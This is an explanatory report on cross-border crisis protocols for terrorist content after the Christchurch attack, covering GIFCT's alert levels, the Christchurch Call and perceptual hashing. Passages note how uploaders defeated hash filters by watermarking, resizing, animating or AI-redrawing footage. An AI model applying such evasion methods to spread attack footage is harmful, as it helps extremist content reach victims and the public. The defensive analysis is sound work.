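# Terrorist-content crisis protocols linking technology companies and governments across borders

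## What happened online after the Christchurch attack?

A terrorist-content crisis protocol is a standing arrangement by which technology companies and governments alert one another when footage of an attack starts to spread online. The usual trigger is perpetrator-produced content, meaning video, images or text made by an attacker or accomplice rather than a bystander. The two main protocols belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit body of technology companies, and to the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. Both date from 2019. On 15 March that year, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The protocols that followed could also serve as a model for emergencies in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and several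 companies and countries have to act within hours or days.

### The broadcast and the copies

The attacker arranged for the video to spread before he began filming. According to New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack, he posted an anonymous message at 1.28 pm on 8chan, a discussion board with a white supremacist following, and directed readers to his Facebook page. The Commission found that he meant to enlist them in spreading the footage and that he succeeded. The livestream began at 1.33 pm, seven minutes before the shooting. Police received the first emergency call at 1.41 pm, and the stream stopped at 1.51 pm, as he drove towards the second mosque.

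Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice-president, reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the livestream of the attack was viewed fewer than 200 times during the broadcast and about 4,000 times in total before Facebook removed the original. None of the live viewers reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream started, at about 2.02 pm on the Commission's timings, when the shooting at both mosques was already over. Before anyone alerted Facebook, someone on 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

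Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attack video in the first 24 hours, as Sonderby (2019) reported for the company in *Update on New Zealand*. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so nobody saw those on Facebook. The other 300,000 or so, about one in five, were posted and removed later.

These numbers come from Facebook and count only what the company caught. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* noted that Facebook had not disclosed the full extent of users' engagement with the uploaded videos, or how long they stayed up on average. The figure of 4,000 views covers a single file, and the audience for the 300,000 copies could have been far larger.

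Other services had the same trouble. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said in a radio interview that the footage was being uploaded about once a second at some points in the first few hours (KETR, *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings*, 2019). YouTube took down tens of thousands of versions. Reuters reporters could still find the footage on five platforms up to ten hours after the attack, according to Prothom Alo's *How gunman aired his killings on Facebook*.

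Material connected with the Christchurch attack has never fully disappeared from the internet. It made up 32 percent of the 656 links that New Zealand's investigators of extremist content received in 2025, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026).

### Why each company's effort fell short

Facebook's automatic detection missed the live video. Rosen explained that such a system learns from many thousands of examples, and that footage of this kind is rare. It also resembles a streamed video game, so a more sensitive detector could have overwhelmed the company's reviewers with false alarms. Users did report the video, but Facebook sped up review of recently ended broadcasts only when they were reported for suicide, and these users chose other categories. Facebook learned of the video from the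 police. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) reports that it had been online for nearly an hour by then. Facebook removed it within minutes of hearing from the police.

The next problem was recognising copies. The standard tool is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that software computes from a file. A company that holds the hash of a banned video can spot the same video when someone uploads it again, and can share the hash with another company without sharing the video. Facebook hashed the original video when it removed it. YouTube's engineers hashed the video immediately after the first upload there, according to The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*.

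Hashing worked well on plain copies but much less well on altered ones. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some came from people who had edited it to get past the filters, for instance by adding watermarks, resizing the picture or turning the people in it into animations. Many came from people who weren't trying to evade the filters, but had filmed a television with a phone or recorded their computer screen and sent the result to a friend. Facebook resorted to matching the soundtrack, using audio technology that was still experimental.

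YouTube went further and removed whatever its software flagged without waiting for human moderators. It also disabled searches for recent uploads. Mohan accepted that the automatic removals would include legitimate news reports, and left their publishers to appeal.

Each of these measures applied only to the services of the company that took it. Rosen believed that the wider circulation began with the copy that the 8chan user had linked to, because many later videos carried the same traces, such as a bookmarks toolbar visible in a screen recording. According to Just Security, after Facebook had mostly cleared the recording from its own site, people shared it on services such as YouTube, and it then returned to Facebook in modified form. A company could therefore remove copies fairly well and still receive new ones from users of other services. Television channels and news websites also spread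 the footage by showing parts of it.

Governments had no single contact to call. Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, told the NZ Herald that her office had been trying to reach YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft and asking, "What are we doing?" The police did get through to Facebook, and that contact worked quickly, but it connected only one agency with one company. New Zealand's internet providers had no framework to follow and decided by themselves to block sites that hosted the video. Ardern applauded them, though she thought it wrong to leave such decisions to individual firms.

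She also told the Herald that closer coordination and a quicker response would have prevented the large-scale spread. That seems only partly right. YouTube knew about the video early and had its hash, but was overwhelmed anyway because altered versions got past its matching software. Coordination could still plausibly have shortened the delay between one company finding a new version and the others learning of it. Neither Facebook's account nor YouTube's gives enough detail to estimate how many copies that would have stopped.

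### What the companies already had

Before the attack, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube already had a forum for cooperation, GIFCT, which they had founded in a joint announcement on 26 June 2017 (Microsoft, 2017). They planned to improve the industry's existing shared database of hashes, pay for research, and exchange knowledge with smaller companies, governments and civil society groups. Their announcement did not include an emergency procedure.

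So in March 2019 GIFCT's members improvised, staying in close contact with one another. Sonderby reported that Facebook had added more than 800 versions of the video to the shared database, along with web addresses and notes on how it was enforcing its own rules. GIFCT later modelled its first formal alert, the Content Incident Protocol, on this response. *Incident Response Activity* lists Christchurch first in its log of past alerts and labels it a "prototype".

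Every later entry in that log is an activation, the formal decision to start an alert for a particular attack. When an attacker's own material is circulating, GIFCT's industry-led Operating Board must make that decision. Unlike in March 2019, someone now has the job of deciding, and the decision starts a known series of messages between companies.

### The Christchurch Call

New Zealand's officials chose a voluntary approach early. Paul Ash, who ran the country's National Cyber Policy Office, recalled in an interview with Scoop's *The Nation* that his team had advised Ardern to work internationally and with the large platforms. The officials told the companies that neither side wanted this content online. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, introduced the officials to the right people at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon.

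Ardern found a partner in the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had two technology meetings planned in Paris for mid-May, which left little time. Officials from both countries met company executives in California on 1 and 2 May. According to the NZ Herald, the text of the Christchurch Call went through six versions in ten days. Making it voluntary allowed some flexibility and let a single text apply in many jurisdictions. Ardern and Macron launched the Call on 15 May 2019, two months after the attack. The Spinoff's *The Christchurch call* (2019) lists the founding supporters as 17 countries, the European Commission and eight companies or services: Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube.

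The Christchurch Call groups its commitments by who makes them. On their own, governments promise to address the causes of violent extremism through education and efforts to reduce inequality, to enforce existing laws, and to encourage news organisations not to amplify terrorist material. They also agree to consider further steps, which may include regulation.

The companies' own commitments are more specific. They promise to try to stop people uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, to remove it immediately and permanently, and to give users a way to appeal. They also promise to take immediate measures on livestreaming, publish regular figures on what they remove, examine whether their recommendation algorithms lead people towards such material, and invest in GIFCT.

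The joint commitments cover research into detection, help for smaller platforms and cooperation with police. The Call's crisis protocol grew from one of them, in which governments and companies agree to develop processes that let them "respond rapidly, effectively and in a coordinated manner" when terrorist content spreads after an attack. They add that this "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol", and that any such process must be consistent with human rights protections. The commitment binds nobody to a deadline or a design, and the Call has no penalty for a supporter who does nothing.

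The United States stayed out of the Christchurch Call in 2019, citing freedom of expression and of the press, McCulloch reported in *Christchurch Call*. New Zealand's opposition leader dismissed the initiative as a "big talkfest". Bromell, a policy researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, thought its stated goal of eliminating terrorist content was impossible without draconian censorship, but he did not think this excused governments from acting.

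Accounts also differ on who had a say in the Christchurch Call. Badiei (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder*, wrote that governments and companies negotiated the text and consulted civil society only once it was final. In a memoir passage quoted by the NZ Herald, Smith wrote that civil society groups attended the California meetings. Both accounts could be true if the groups attended but had little influence over the wording.

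### The protocols of September 2019

The practical results came four months later, on 23 September, at a meeting during the United Nations General Assembly in New York. That day GIFCT (2019), until then a consortium run by its member companies, announced that it would become an independent organisation with an executive director and its own staff. Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp were joining. GIFCT also said that it had introduced the Content Incident Protocol and that its members had contributed more than 200,000 hashes to the shared database.

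At the same meeting, Ardern presented the Call's own crisis response protocol. RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, described it as a shared set of expectations about "exactly who to contact" after another attack like Christchurch. By then, the Call's supporters had grown to 48 countries and three international organisations, according to Scoop's *Progress made on eliminating terrorist content online*.

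These two announcements came on the same day at the same meeting, but they concern separate systems. GIFCT's alerts run between companies, and the companies decide when to start one. The Call's protocol connects governments with companies and has its own threshold for use. The European Union has a third arrangement, the EU Crisis Protocol, which the European Commission's *The revised EU Crisis Protocol* (2023) describes as a voluntary mechanism that also grew out of Christchurch.

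The designers meant the three protocols to connect. In *Shared Crisis Response Protocol*, a release for a test of the Call's protocol in Wellington that December, Ardern (2019) said it should "complement and interact with" the other two. One connection is that GIFCT informs the relevant governments, as well as its members, when it activates an alert for an attacker's footage. For another, a working group whose results GIFCT (2021) published took on the task of creating a confidential directory of contacts, so that participating governments and member companies could find one another during an attack.

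## How does an alert pass between rival companies?

Alerts between technology companies go through GIFCT's staff. A company that finds an attacker's video on its service shares what it knows over a common channel, so it doesn't have to contact its competitors one at a time. It gives them no data about its users. It can also add a hash of the file to GIFCT's hash-sharing database. GIFCT calls the whole system the Incident Response Framework (IRF).

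### From first reports to a possible alert

Before an alert can go out, someone has to notice the attack. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022), a review of the response to a supermarket shooting, describes GIFCT as a small organisation with limited capacity. To learn of attacks, its staff relied on online tools, GIFCT's members, and contacts in governments and police forces. They had also been testing several technology services that detect reports of new attacks.

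At this stage, staff and members mostly exchange news and try to establish what has happened and whether it has an online element. GIFCT calls these messages awareness communications. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, members and staff shared news of 113 incidents of offline violence that year, while GIFCT started a formal alert for only 14. Even without an alert, the messages give each company's moderators the background they need to apply their own rules, and they mean the companies are already in contact if footage appears.

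GIFCT may also contact particular companies before it alerts everyone. In August 2024, attackers took hostages and killed people in Volgograd, Russia, and released videos. GIFCT (2024) reported that it contacted the members on whose services the material had appeared and began checking the case against its criteria. It alerted all members afterwards.

### The four conditions of the Content Incident Protocol

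From 2019 to 2025, GIFCT's highest alert was the Content Incident Protocol (CIP). GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets out four conditions, and a case had to meet all of them:

1. A real-world terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event had taken place.
2. A perpetrator or accomplice had live-streamed or recorded video.
3. The video depicted murder or attempted murder.
4. The video was circulating on GIFCT members' platforms, or so broadly online that its arrival there appeared inevitable.

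The wording varied a little. In its transparency report for 2022, GIFCT (2022) required the event to be "ongoing".

The first condition includes "mass violence" because the motive may be unknown in the first hours. That explanation comes from a comparison of crisis protocols that New Zealand's government led for a GIFCT working group, presented in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022). The EU Crisis Protocol and the Christchurch Call's protocol both require a link to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack. GIFCT's wider wording lets it act sooner, but it also covers attacks that may turn out to have no ideological motive. That happened in September 2022, when a gunman live-streamed part of a series of shootings in Memphis, Tennessee. GIFCT (2022) later acknowledged that the case raised new questions about hashing an attacker's footage when nobody had identified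 a violent extremist ideology.

Footage shot by bystanders did not count under the second condition, and the rules of the hash-sharing database did not allow members to add it. A witness may be warning other people or recording evidence, and a journalist may need the footage. But when the working group rehearsed an attack in April 2022, participants had trouble distinguishing an attacker's footage from that of security cameras and bystanders, and judging whether someone was sharing a clip to support the attack or to condemn it.

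The fourth condition sets no minimum number of copies or views, so GIFCT could start an alert while a video was still rare. That is probably when an alert helps most, but someone had to judge from very little information whether the video's spread was "inevitable".

### Two lower levels

The CIP applied only to video, but some attackers publish photographs or a written statement instead, so GIFCT added two lower levels in 2021. Monique Meche of Twitter, who chaired GIFCT's Operating Board that year, explained in GIFCT's *Annual Report* (2021) that other content could do severe harm even when an attack had no live stream. According to the Buffalo debrief, GIFCT included still images because of its working group on crisis response.

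The middle level, the Content Incident, covered an attacker's photos, audio or text. The material had to depict murder, attempted murder or other violence from the attack, and be on a member's platform or bound to arrive there. Members could share hashes, as they could under the CIP.

The lowest level, called Incident, was for cases where the facts were less certain. It covered an ongoing attack, threat or attempt if related content was circulating but nobody could tell what it showed or who had made it. It also covered events that drew international media attention and appeared to have a significant online element. In June 2022 either of these was enough, but by the transparency report for that year, GIFCT required both. An Incident did not open the hash-sharing database, because members might have added bystander footage.

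The two upper levels overlapped. Under the four conditions, an attacker's recorded video qualified for the CIP just as a live stream did. Yet GIFCT declared only a Content Incident in June 2022, when attackers released a video of a killing in Udaipur, India. It did the same for Volgograd, where members added about 252 video signals to the database. In practice, GIFCT seems to have kept the CIP mainly for live streams. GIFCT's *How We Implement Our Mission and Our Incident Response Framework* (2023) also describes the level that way.

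### The decision and the alert

The formal decision on an attacker's footage then goes to the Operating Board. GIFCT stated that "no one individual or organization" could activate the CIP. The rule for today's equivalent is similar, except that GIFCT now describes a decision by the Board "and, as needed, the Executive Director". GIFCT doesn't explain when the director must agree, and it gives no voting rule or time limit.

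Because the decision is joint, no company can commit its competitors to an alert on its own. The decision could also take longer, since people from several companies have to respond at whatever hour an attack happens. GIFCT's notices give the time of activation but not when the Board began considering it, so it isn't clear from them how long this step usually takes.

After the Board decides, the staff tell all members that the alert is active and enable hash sharing. They keep sending members information about the event and the attacker from news reports, public posts and other open sources, and consult outside experts where that helps. Members also send information. In a testimonial in GIFCT's own annual report (2025), the live-streaming service Twitch said that the exchange had helped it act faster and that it had passed useful intelligence to other platforms.

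Some GIFCT members receive alerts without using the hash-sharing database. For them, an alert consists of information and advice. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and it listed 23 companies and services that had connected to the database or were connecting to it. A company has to complete an information-sharing agreement before it gets access.

GIFCT can notify the affected government through an intermediary. It alerted the US government after the Buffalo shooting, but after the Volgograd attack it asked the United Nations to relay the information to Russia, and also told the Christchurch Call. GIFCT also informs its Independent Advisory Committee, whose members come from civil society, academia, governments and international bodies, when it activates the protocol.

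GIFCT notifies the public last. It had committed to publishing a notice whenever it activated one of the two upper levels, but the delay has varied. The notice about Volgograd appeared roughly seven hours after the activation. GIFCT's *CIP Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Pirkkala, Finland* (2025) appeared a little over an hour after the activation. In September 2026, after an attack in Rome, the delay was 19 minutes. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, though GIFCT promised better public notification when it redesigned the system in 2025.

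### Closing the alert and reviewing it

A CIP formally ended when members could confirm that the volume of the content and its potential impact had noticeably decreased. In its more recent notices, GIFCT bases the closing of an alert on the time since the violence ended and on what members report about attempts to upload new versions. It gives no numerical threshold for either, so closing an alert is a matter of judgement and depends on what the companies tell GIFCT.

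Alerts usually close after about a day. The Buffalo alert lasted just under 26 hours and the Volgograd alert about 25. In December 2025, GIFCT (2025) kept an alert open for about 31.5 hours after an attack in Moscow Oblast, Russia.

The footage keeps circulating after the alert closes, as continuing reports of Christchurch material in New Zealand show. Members can keep adding hashes of new versions, and each company continues to enforce its own rules. If members report a substantial rise in the material's spread, GIFCT may seek to reactivate the alert. It included that provision in its notices for both Volgograd and Pirkkala.

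The last step is a debrief, which GIFCT made a formal part of the procedure on the advice of a 2021 working group and a human rights assessment. GIFCT first carried it out in full in 2022, after the attacks in Buffalo and Memphis. Each time, it met with its members alone, then held a second meeting that included governments and civil society groups.

The published account of the Buffalo debrief, which came out about six weeks after the attack, acknowledges that two planned kinds of hash sharing were not ready when the gunman struck. A year earlier, GIFCT had announced that members would be able to share hashes of attackers' manifestos in PDF form and of web addresses that host terrorist content. The gunman's manifesto was circulating, and people could post links to copies of his video on other sites.

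Since 2024, members have also received a bulletin after each activation. It covers the attack and the ideology or movement behind it, and includes practical information for moderators and investigators when GIFCT has any.

GIFCT rehearses the procedure between attacks. In September 2019, company representatives, European police and officials from several governments worked through a six-part scenario at the headquarters of Europol, the EU's police agency, in The Hague. In the first half of 2022, GIFCT ran two more exercises, one on how a response affects users' and victims' rights and one on the members' communication channel.

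### Why GIFCT replaced the three levels

By 2024, GIFCT and its members wanted to reconsider the whole framework. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* set out a plan for about five meetings of an Incident Response Working Group between July and November. Participants were to review past activations of the CIP, study cases from different regions, and look at AI-generated and other synthetic content.

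GIFCT also worked with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, a research centre, on a review and a series of expert discussions that led to a report, *Future-Proofing GIFCT's Incident Response*. According to GIFCT, many participants worried that AI-generated content would become more common around attacks. They also worried about violence by self-radicalised people and members of accelerationist movements, which hope to hasten the collapse of society. The working group's own report followed in February 2025.

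On 24 September 2025, GIFCT launched the new framework and retired the CIP, the Content Incident and the Incident. In its announcement, GIFCT (2025) credited an independent review of its policies, the working group, and feedback from earlier activations. It promised a more streamlined process that would cover a broader range of harms.

The old criteria suggest some of the reasons. GIFCT had ranked its levels by the severity of the online threat, with an attacker's video at the top. An attack could qualify only for the lowest level if the attacker filmed nothing but left years of posts on several services, or if almost nothing was known about the attack yet. Companies need different help in these two cases, because in the first they can search their own services for the attacker's accounts and contacts, while in the second they mostly have to wait for facts.

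GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the current types as "non-hierarchical". GIFCT chooses between them based on what the attacker did online and how much anyone knows about it.

| Type of alert | What triggers it | What members share or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI) | Content made by a perpetrator, and directly related to a terrorist or violent extremist event, is online | Hashes of that content, updates on the event, and open-source information about the event and the attacker |
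| Digital Footprint Incident (DFI) | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack | Information about how the attacker used online services, and support across platforms; no hashes of attack footage |
| Incident Advisory (IA) | The facts are highly unclear, or the event has no obvious end | News and support as the event develops; no hashes of attack footage unless GIFCT changes the alert to a PCI |

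GIFCT's list of attacks for which it had enabled hash sharing by the end of 2025 includes the PCI for Moscow Oblast, but none of that year's DFIs or IAs. Members can still hash other terrorist material, such as an organisation's propaganda, without an alert. GIFCT noted in 2023 that members had added the vast majority of the hashes in the database when no alert was active.

The PCI replaces both the CIP and the Content Incident, so GIFCT no longer has to decide which of the two a recorded video belongs to. Its general definition is also looser than the old four conditions, since it mentions neither video nor murder. But it refers to a "terrorist or violent extremist event" and leaves out mass violence. This may be shorthand, because GIFCT still says the framework as a whole covers mass violence.

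The DFI, the most distinct addition, is meant to help members discover the tactics of attackers who use their services, even when there is no footage to remove. The first DFI in GIFCT's log followed an attack in Evergreen, Colorado, on 10 September 2025, two weeks before the public launch.

GIFCT can use an IA temporarily and move to one of the other types once it knows more. An IA also suits events that last more than a day. After the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, GIFCT activated an Incident, its lowest level at the time, and then supplied its members with analysis of the war that followed. An IA seems a better match than an Incident for such continuing analysis.

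GIFCT let its members practise with the new types at their 2025 annual forum, in an exercise that simulated a response in real time.

### The Rome alert of September 2026

GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Rome* (2026) shows the current procedure from start to finish. GIFCT activated a PCI at 3:11 p.m. US Eastern time on 21 September, when its staff and the member companies were already exchanging messages about the violence in case it met the criteria. The first public notice followed at 3:30 p.m.

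GIFCT alerted all its members to the activation and let them share hashes of the attacker's images and video, along with other relevant information, through internal channels. It kept sending open-source information about the event and the attacker. It also informed the Italian government and the Independent Advisory Committee. Meanwhile, individual companies searched their own services for the content and reviewed what they found under their own terms of service.

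GIFCT closed the alert at 2:19 p.m. the next day, after 23 hours and 8 minutes, on its usual two grounds. It published a summary the following morning and said it would hold debriefs with members and its wider community.

In those 23 hours, members added about 42 visually distinct items to the database. Each item is a cluster of hashes of images or videos that look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. A copy with slightly different compression would normally belong to an existing cluster, while a heavily edited one could form a new one. The count therefore gives an idea of how many different versions and images the companies identified. As GIFCT had explained after Buffalo, such a count doesn't measure how often people uploaded or watched the material.

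The summary of the Rome alert doesn't give the time at which the attacker's content first appeared, so readers can't work out how quickly GIFCT reacted. It also omits the number of copies that companies removed or blocked because of a shared hash. Without these figures, the summary is weak evidence of how much the procedure achieved, though it is good evidence that the members and staff followed it.

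### What each company still decides for itself

Each company decides what to do when an upload to its service matches a hash in the database. In the process GIFCT describes, the platform flags the match for human review, confirms that the content is the same, and then acts according to its own policies. An activation doesn't require members to remove anything, and one member's hash doesn't trigger automatic removal on another's service.

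Two companies can therefore respond differently to the same alert. One might delete every copy, while another leaves up a news report containing a short extract. GIFCT's Rome summary is consistent with this, noting that members reviewed content which people had shared "in a range of contexts". The alert also sets no deadline. A company with few moderators may take much longer than Meta or YouTube to review its matches, and GIFCT has no power to make it work faster.

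This freedom probably makes it easier for rivals to take part, because a company can join without giving its competitors any say over its rules. It also means the benefit of an alert depends on what each member does with it.

GIFCT's 2023 statement limits the framework to deliberate efforts to misuse technology as part of a terrorist or violent extremist attack, or to amplify one. Only members can use the channel. X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025, so it no longer has a member's access to these alerts or to the shared hashes.

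## What does sharing a hash do, and what does it miss?

The type of hash companies share affects how many copies of a video they can find. GIFCT's database holds both exact hashes, which change completely when a file is altered, and approximate hashes, which still match after small changes.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

An exact, or cryptographic, hash identifies a single file. It is designed so that changing even one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash. MD5, an older formula of this sort, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins 9e107d9d. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the code begins e4d909c2, and comparing the two codes would not reveal that the sentences are nearly the same.

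*Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023), written by GIFCT's then director of technology, describes such hashes as quick to compute, small to store and very precise. But they miss any copy that differs at all from the original. A copy can differ even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because many services compress videos on upload.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so a small change to the picture usually changes only a few bits. A simplified example appears in Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a paper from the UK's communications regulator. Software divides a picture into blocks and gives each block a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Ofcom's picture produces 25 digits:

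01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Suppose that someone uploads a slightly altered copy, and the software computes this:

01000 01110 01010 01111 11010

The eighth and the last digits differ, so the distance between the two hashes is 2. A company has to choose a threshold, the largest distance it will treat as a match. With a threshold of 3, the altered copy matches and a different picture at a distance of 5 doesn't. If the company raised the threshold to 5, the different picture would match too.

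PDQ, an image hash published by Meta, works on the same principle with 256 bits, according to the company's description of the software. It treats a picture as a mixture of light and dark waves, measures the strength of 256 wave patterns, and gives each pattern a 1 if it is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is not. PDQ's specification recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12 percent of the total, according to software documentation on pkg.go.dev. It also recommends discarding the hash of any picture with a quality score of 49 or lower. A nearly blank frame, for instance, has too little detail to produce a distinctive hash.

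The distances in the following table are invented, but the hash length of 256 bits and the threshold of 31 are PDQ's.

| Uploaded picture | Bits that differ from the stored hash | Threshold of 15 | Threshold of 31 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly compressed copy | 6 | Match | Match | Match |
| Copy with a visible change | 24 | No match | Match | Match |
| Heavily changed copy | 52 | No match | No match | Match |
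| Innocent picture with a similar layout | 57 | No match | No match | Match |
| Unrelated picture | 126 | No match | No match | No match |

A threshold of 31 misses the heavily changed copy, while a threshold of 60 catches it but also flags the innocent picture. No threshold in this example catches all three copies and excludes the innocent picture with a wide margin on both sides, because the heavily changed copy and the innocent picture differ by only five bits in their distance from the original's hash.

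False matches at a threshold of 31 bits come mostly from pictures that look alike, such as two pages of text with the same layout. Chance alone would almost never produce one, because two unrelated hashes that agreed only by chance would differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. False matches may be a tiny share of uploads, but a large service compares so many uploads with hundreds of thousands of stored items that its reviewers can expect to see some.

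Meta's TMK software computes one 256-kilobyte signature for a whole video. Meta's newer method, vPDQ, hashes individual frames and matches videos by how many similar frames they share. Thorley reported that GIFCT developed a process for PDFs that extracts the text and compares it with other texts.

### One video, two companies

Suppose a moderator at company A finds a video made by an attacker, and GIFCT has activated an alert that permits hash sharing. Company A hashes the video and adds the hash to the database with labels for the attack and the type of content.

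An hour later, someone uploads a smaller copy to company B. Company B's software hashes the upload, checks it against the database and finds that enough frames match. It sends the upload to a human reviewer, who can see B's copy and A's labels but not A's original. The reviewer finds that the upload is a news report containing a few seconds of the video. Company B's rules allow such reports, so the company leaves it up. If the next upload is the same few seconds with a caption praising the attacker, B can remove it under the same rules.

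Company B can also record in the database whether it agrees with the labels and whether the content meets GIFCT's criteria. Company A may then reconsider its entry.

The arrangement also relies on nobody being able to reconstruct a video from its hash. GIFCT states on its database page that this is impossible. Thorley wrote only that nobody could do it "easily", and mentioned indications that AI systems could reverse-engineer some hashing algorithms. That possibility gives GIFCT a reason to control access to the hashes, even though they aren't videos.

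### What may go into the database

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) lists three ways a hash can enter the database. In one, members may add hashes of content produced by a terrorist entity on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. In another, they may add hashes of an attacker's or accomplice's content after an activation that permits hash sharing.

The other way is to pass four tests of the content and the group behind it. The producer must not be a government body. The content must carry a recognisable sign of a violent extremist group or ideology, such as a logo or slogan. Hatred of people based on a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, must be central to the group's beliefs. The content itself must call for violence. Material admitted through these tests must also be an attacker's manifesto, a branded publication, or a link that the organisation Tech Against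 Terrorism has flagged to the company hosting the content.

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN list. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019, then manifestos and links after a review in 2021. GIFCT says it expanded the rules partly because of the counterterrorism field's bias towards Islamist extremism. A rule based on the UN list alone would have excluded most far-right material, including the Christchurch attacker's video.

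The tests are narrow in some respects. An attacker's video could fail them if he belongs to no group and displays no symbol, though it can still enter through an activation. The tests also exclude all state propaganda, even if it shows killings. The company that submits a hash has to interpret these tests, and GIFCT acknowledges that its members define terrorism in slightly different ways.

### How large the database is

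GIFCT reported that the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025. The items were roughly 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. That is about six hashes per item. An item can have several because members use more than one kind of hash, and because slightly different copies of a video count as one item.

About 13 percent of the hashes carried a label for a particular attack, though some attacks accounted for far more hashes than others. About 92 percent carried a label for a type of behaviour. These figures total more than 100 percent, so some hashes must have had both kinds of label. Of the behavioural labels, 76 percent were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 percent for graphic violence, 6 percent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 percent for imminent threats.

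The number of hashes rose by about 123,500 in 2025, while GIFCT's rounded count of distinct items stayed at 408,000. GIFCT doesn't explain why, but members may have mostly added new versions of familiar material, or removed about as many items as they added.

These totals measure what members have found, hashed and kept. Like the count after the Rome alert, they don't show how far anything spread. A video posted once could have as many hashes as one that reached millions of viewers. The totals can also rise because GIFCT adopts another type of hash, even if what terrorists post hasn't changed.

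GIFCT's published figures leave out matches and removals. When the database had only 200,000 hashes, the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* criticized GIFCT for giving the number of hashes but not how much content companies had identified, removed or blocked with them. Thorley accepted in 2023 that counting hashes wasn't enough to judge the database's value. GIFCT has since published more about the labels, but its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 still give no total for matches.

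### Which companies check it

Only some GIFCT members check their uploads against the database. The 23 companies and services that GIFCT listed at the end of 2025 as integrated, or in the process of integrating, were:

- **Social media, video and messaging:** Dailymotion, Discord, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Twitch, Vimeo, YouTube, Yubo and Zoom.
- **File sharing, links and publishing:** Bitly, Dropbox, Giphy, JustPaste.it, Mailchimp, MEGA and Patreon.
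- **Other services and parent companies:** Google, Meta, Microsoft, Niantic and Yahoo.

The list has fewer independent companies than names, since Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Some may also still have been connecting at the time, so fewer could have been matching uploads than are listed.

GIFCT's list is identical to the 2024 list, except that X is no longer on it. Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025 (Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype), but none of them is on the list. TikTok's absence matters most for an attacker's video, because so many people use it to share short clips. TikTok may well have its own matching system, but the list does not show that it was using the shared hashes.

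GIFCT has continued to grow. GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies in November, and its *Membership* page includes the Bluesky and Spotify logos. GIFCT hasn't said how many of its newer members have connected to the database.

Even companies with access to the shared database can use it differently, because each chooses which hashes to check, what matching threshold to apply and how many reviewers to employ. Approximate matching takes more computing power than exact matching, which is a bigger obstacle for small companies. Thorley considered it a design failure if small companies couldn't afford to use the database, and GIFCT worked with Meta on software to make connecting to it easier.

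### Copies that matching misses

Hash matching can only find something that resembles an item already in the database. During a live stream of a new attack there is nothing to match, so someone has to notice the video first. If a version has changed too much to match, a moderator must find it and add it as a new item before other companies can look for it.

A perceptual hash captures the pattern of light and dark in a picture, not the event it shows. When someone films a screen with a phone, the angle, lighting and borders can all change. Any viewer would still recognise the scene, but the new hash may be too far from the original to match. Editing can have the same effect, even if the editor only wanted to add commentary. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* states that very different images of the same thing won't match.

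An AI tool can redraw a scene so that the people and events remain recognisable but most of the visual pattern is new, and the hash may no longer match. Facebook faced a similar problem after the Christchurch attack, when people turned the footage into animations. AI has made such work cheaper and faster, so moderators may have more versions to find. An AI-edited version that keeps most of the original frames may still match, though.

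If someone posts only the soundtrack of an attack, there is no picture to compare. Thorley identified audio as a gap in 2023, and GIFCT's breakdown of the database at the end of 2025 still listed no audio items. Individual companies can match sound themselves, as Facebook did in 2019.

Machine-learning systems could recognise some of these versions by analysing what a picture depicts. A diagram from Meta's PDQ documentation, described in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, places such systems at the opposite end of a scale from exact hashes. They can find more varied copies but cost more to run. A hash match at least points to a known item, whereas a classifier has to determine whether a previously unseen file belongs to a forbidden category.

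### News and evidence caught by mistake

False matches are probably the easiest errors to correct, because a reviewer can see that the two pictures show different things. News reports are harder, because a broadcaster that shows part of an attacker's video uses the same frames as a supporter who reposts it. The software correctly matches both. The two uses differ in their commentary, caption and purpose, none of which are part of the hash.

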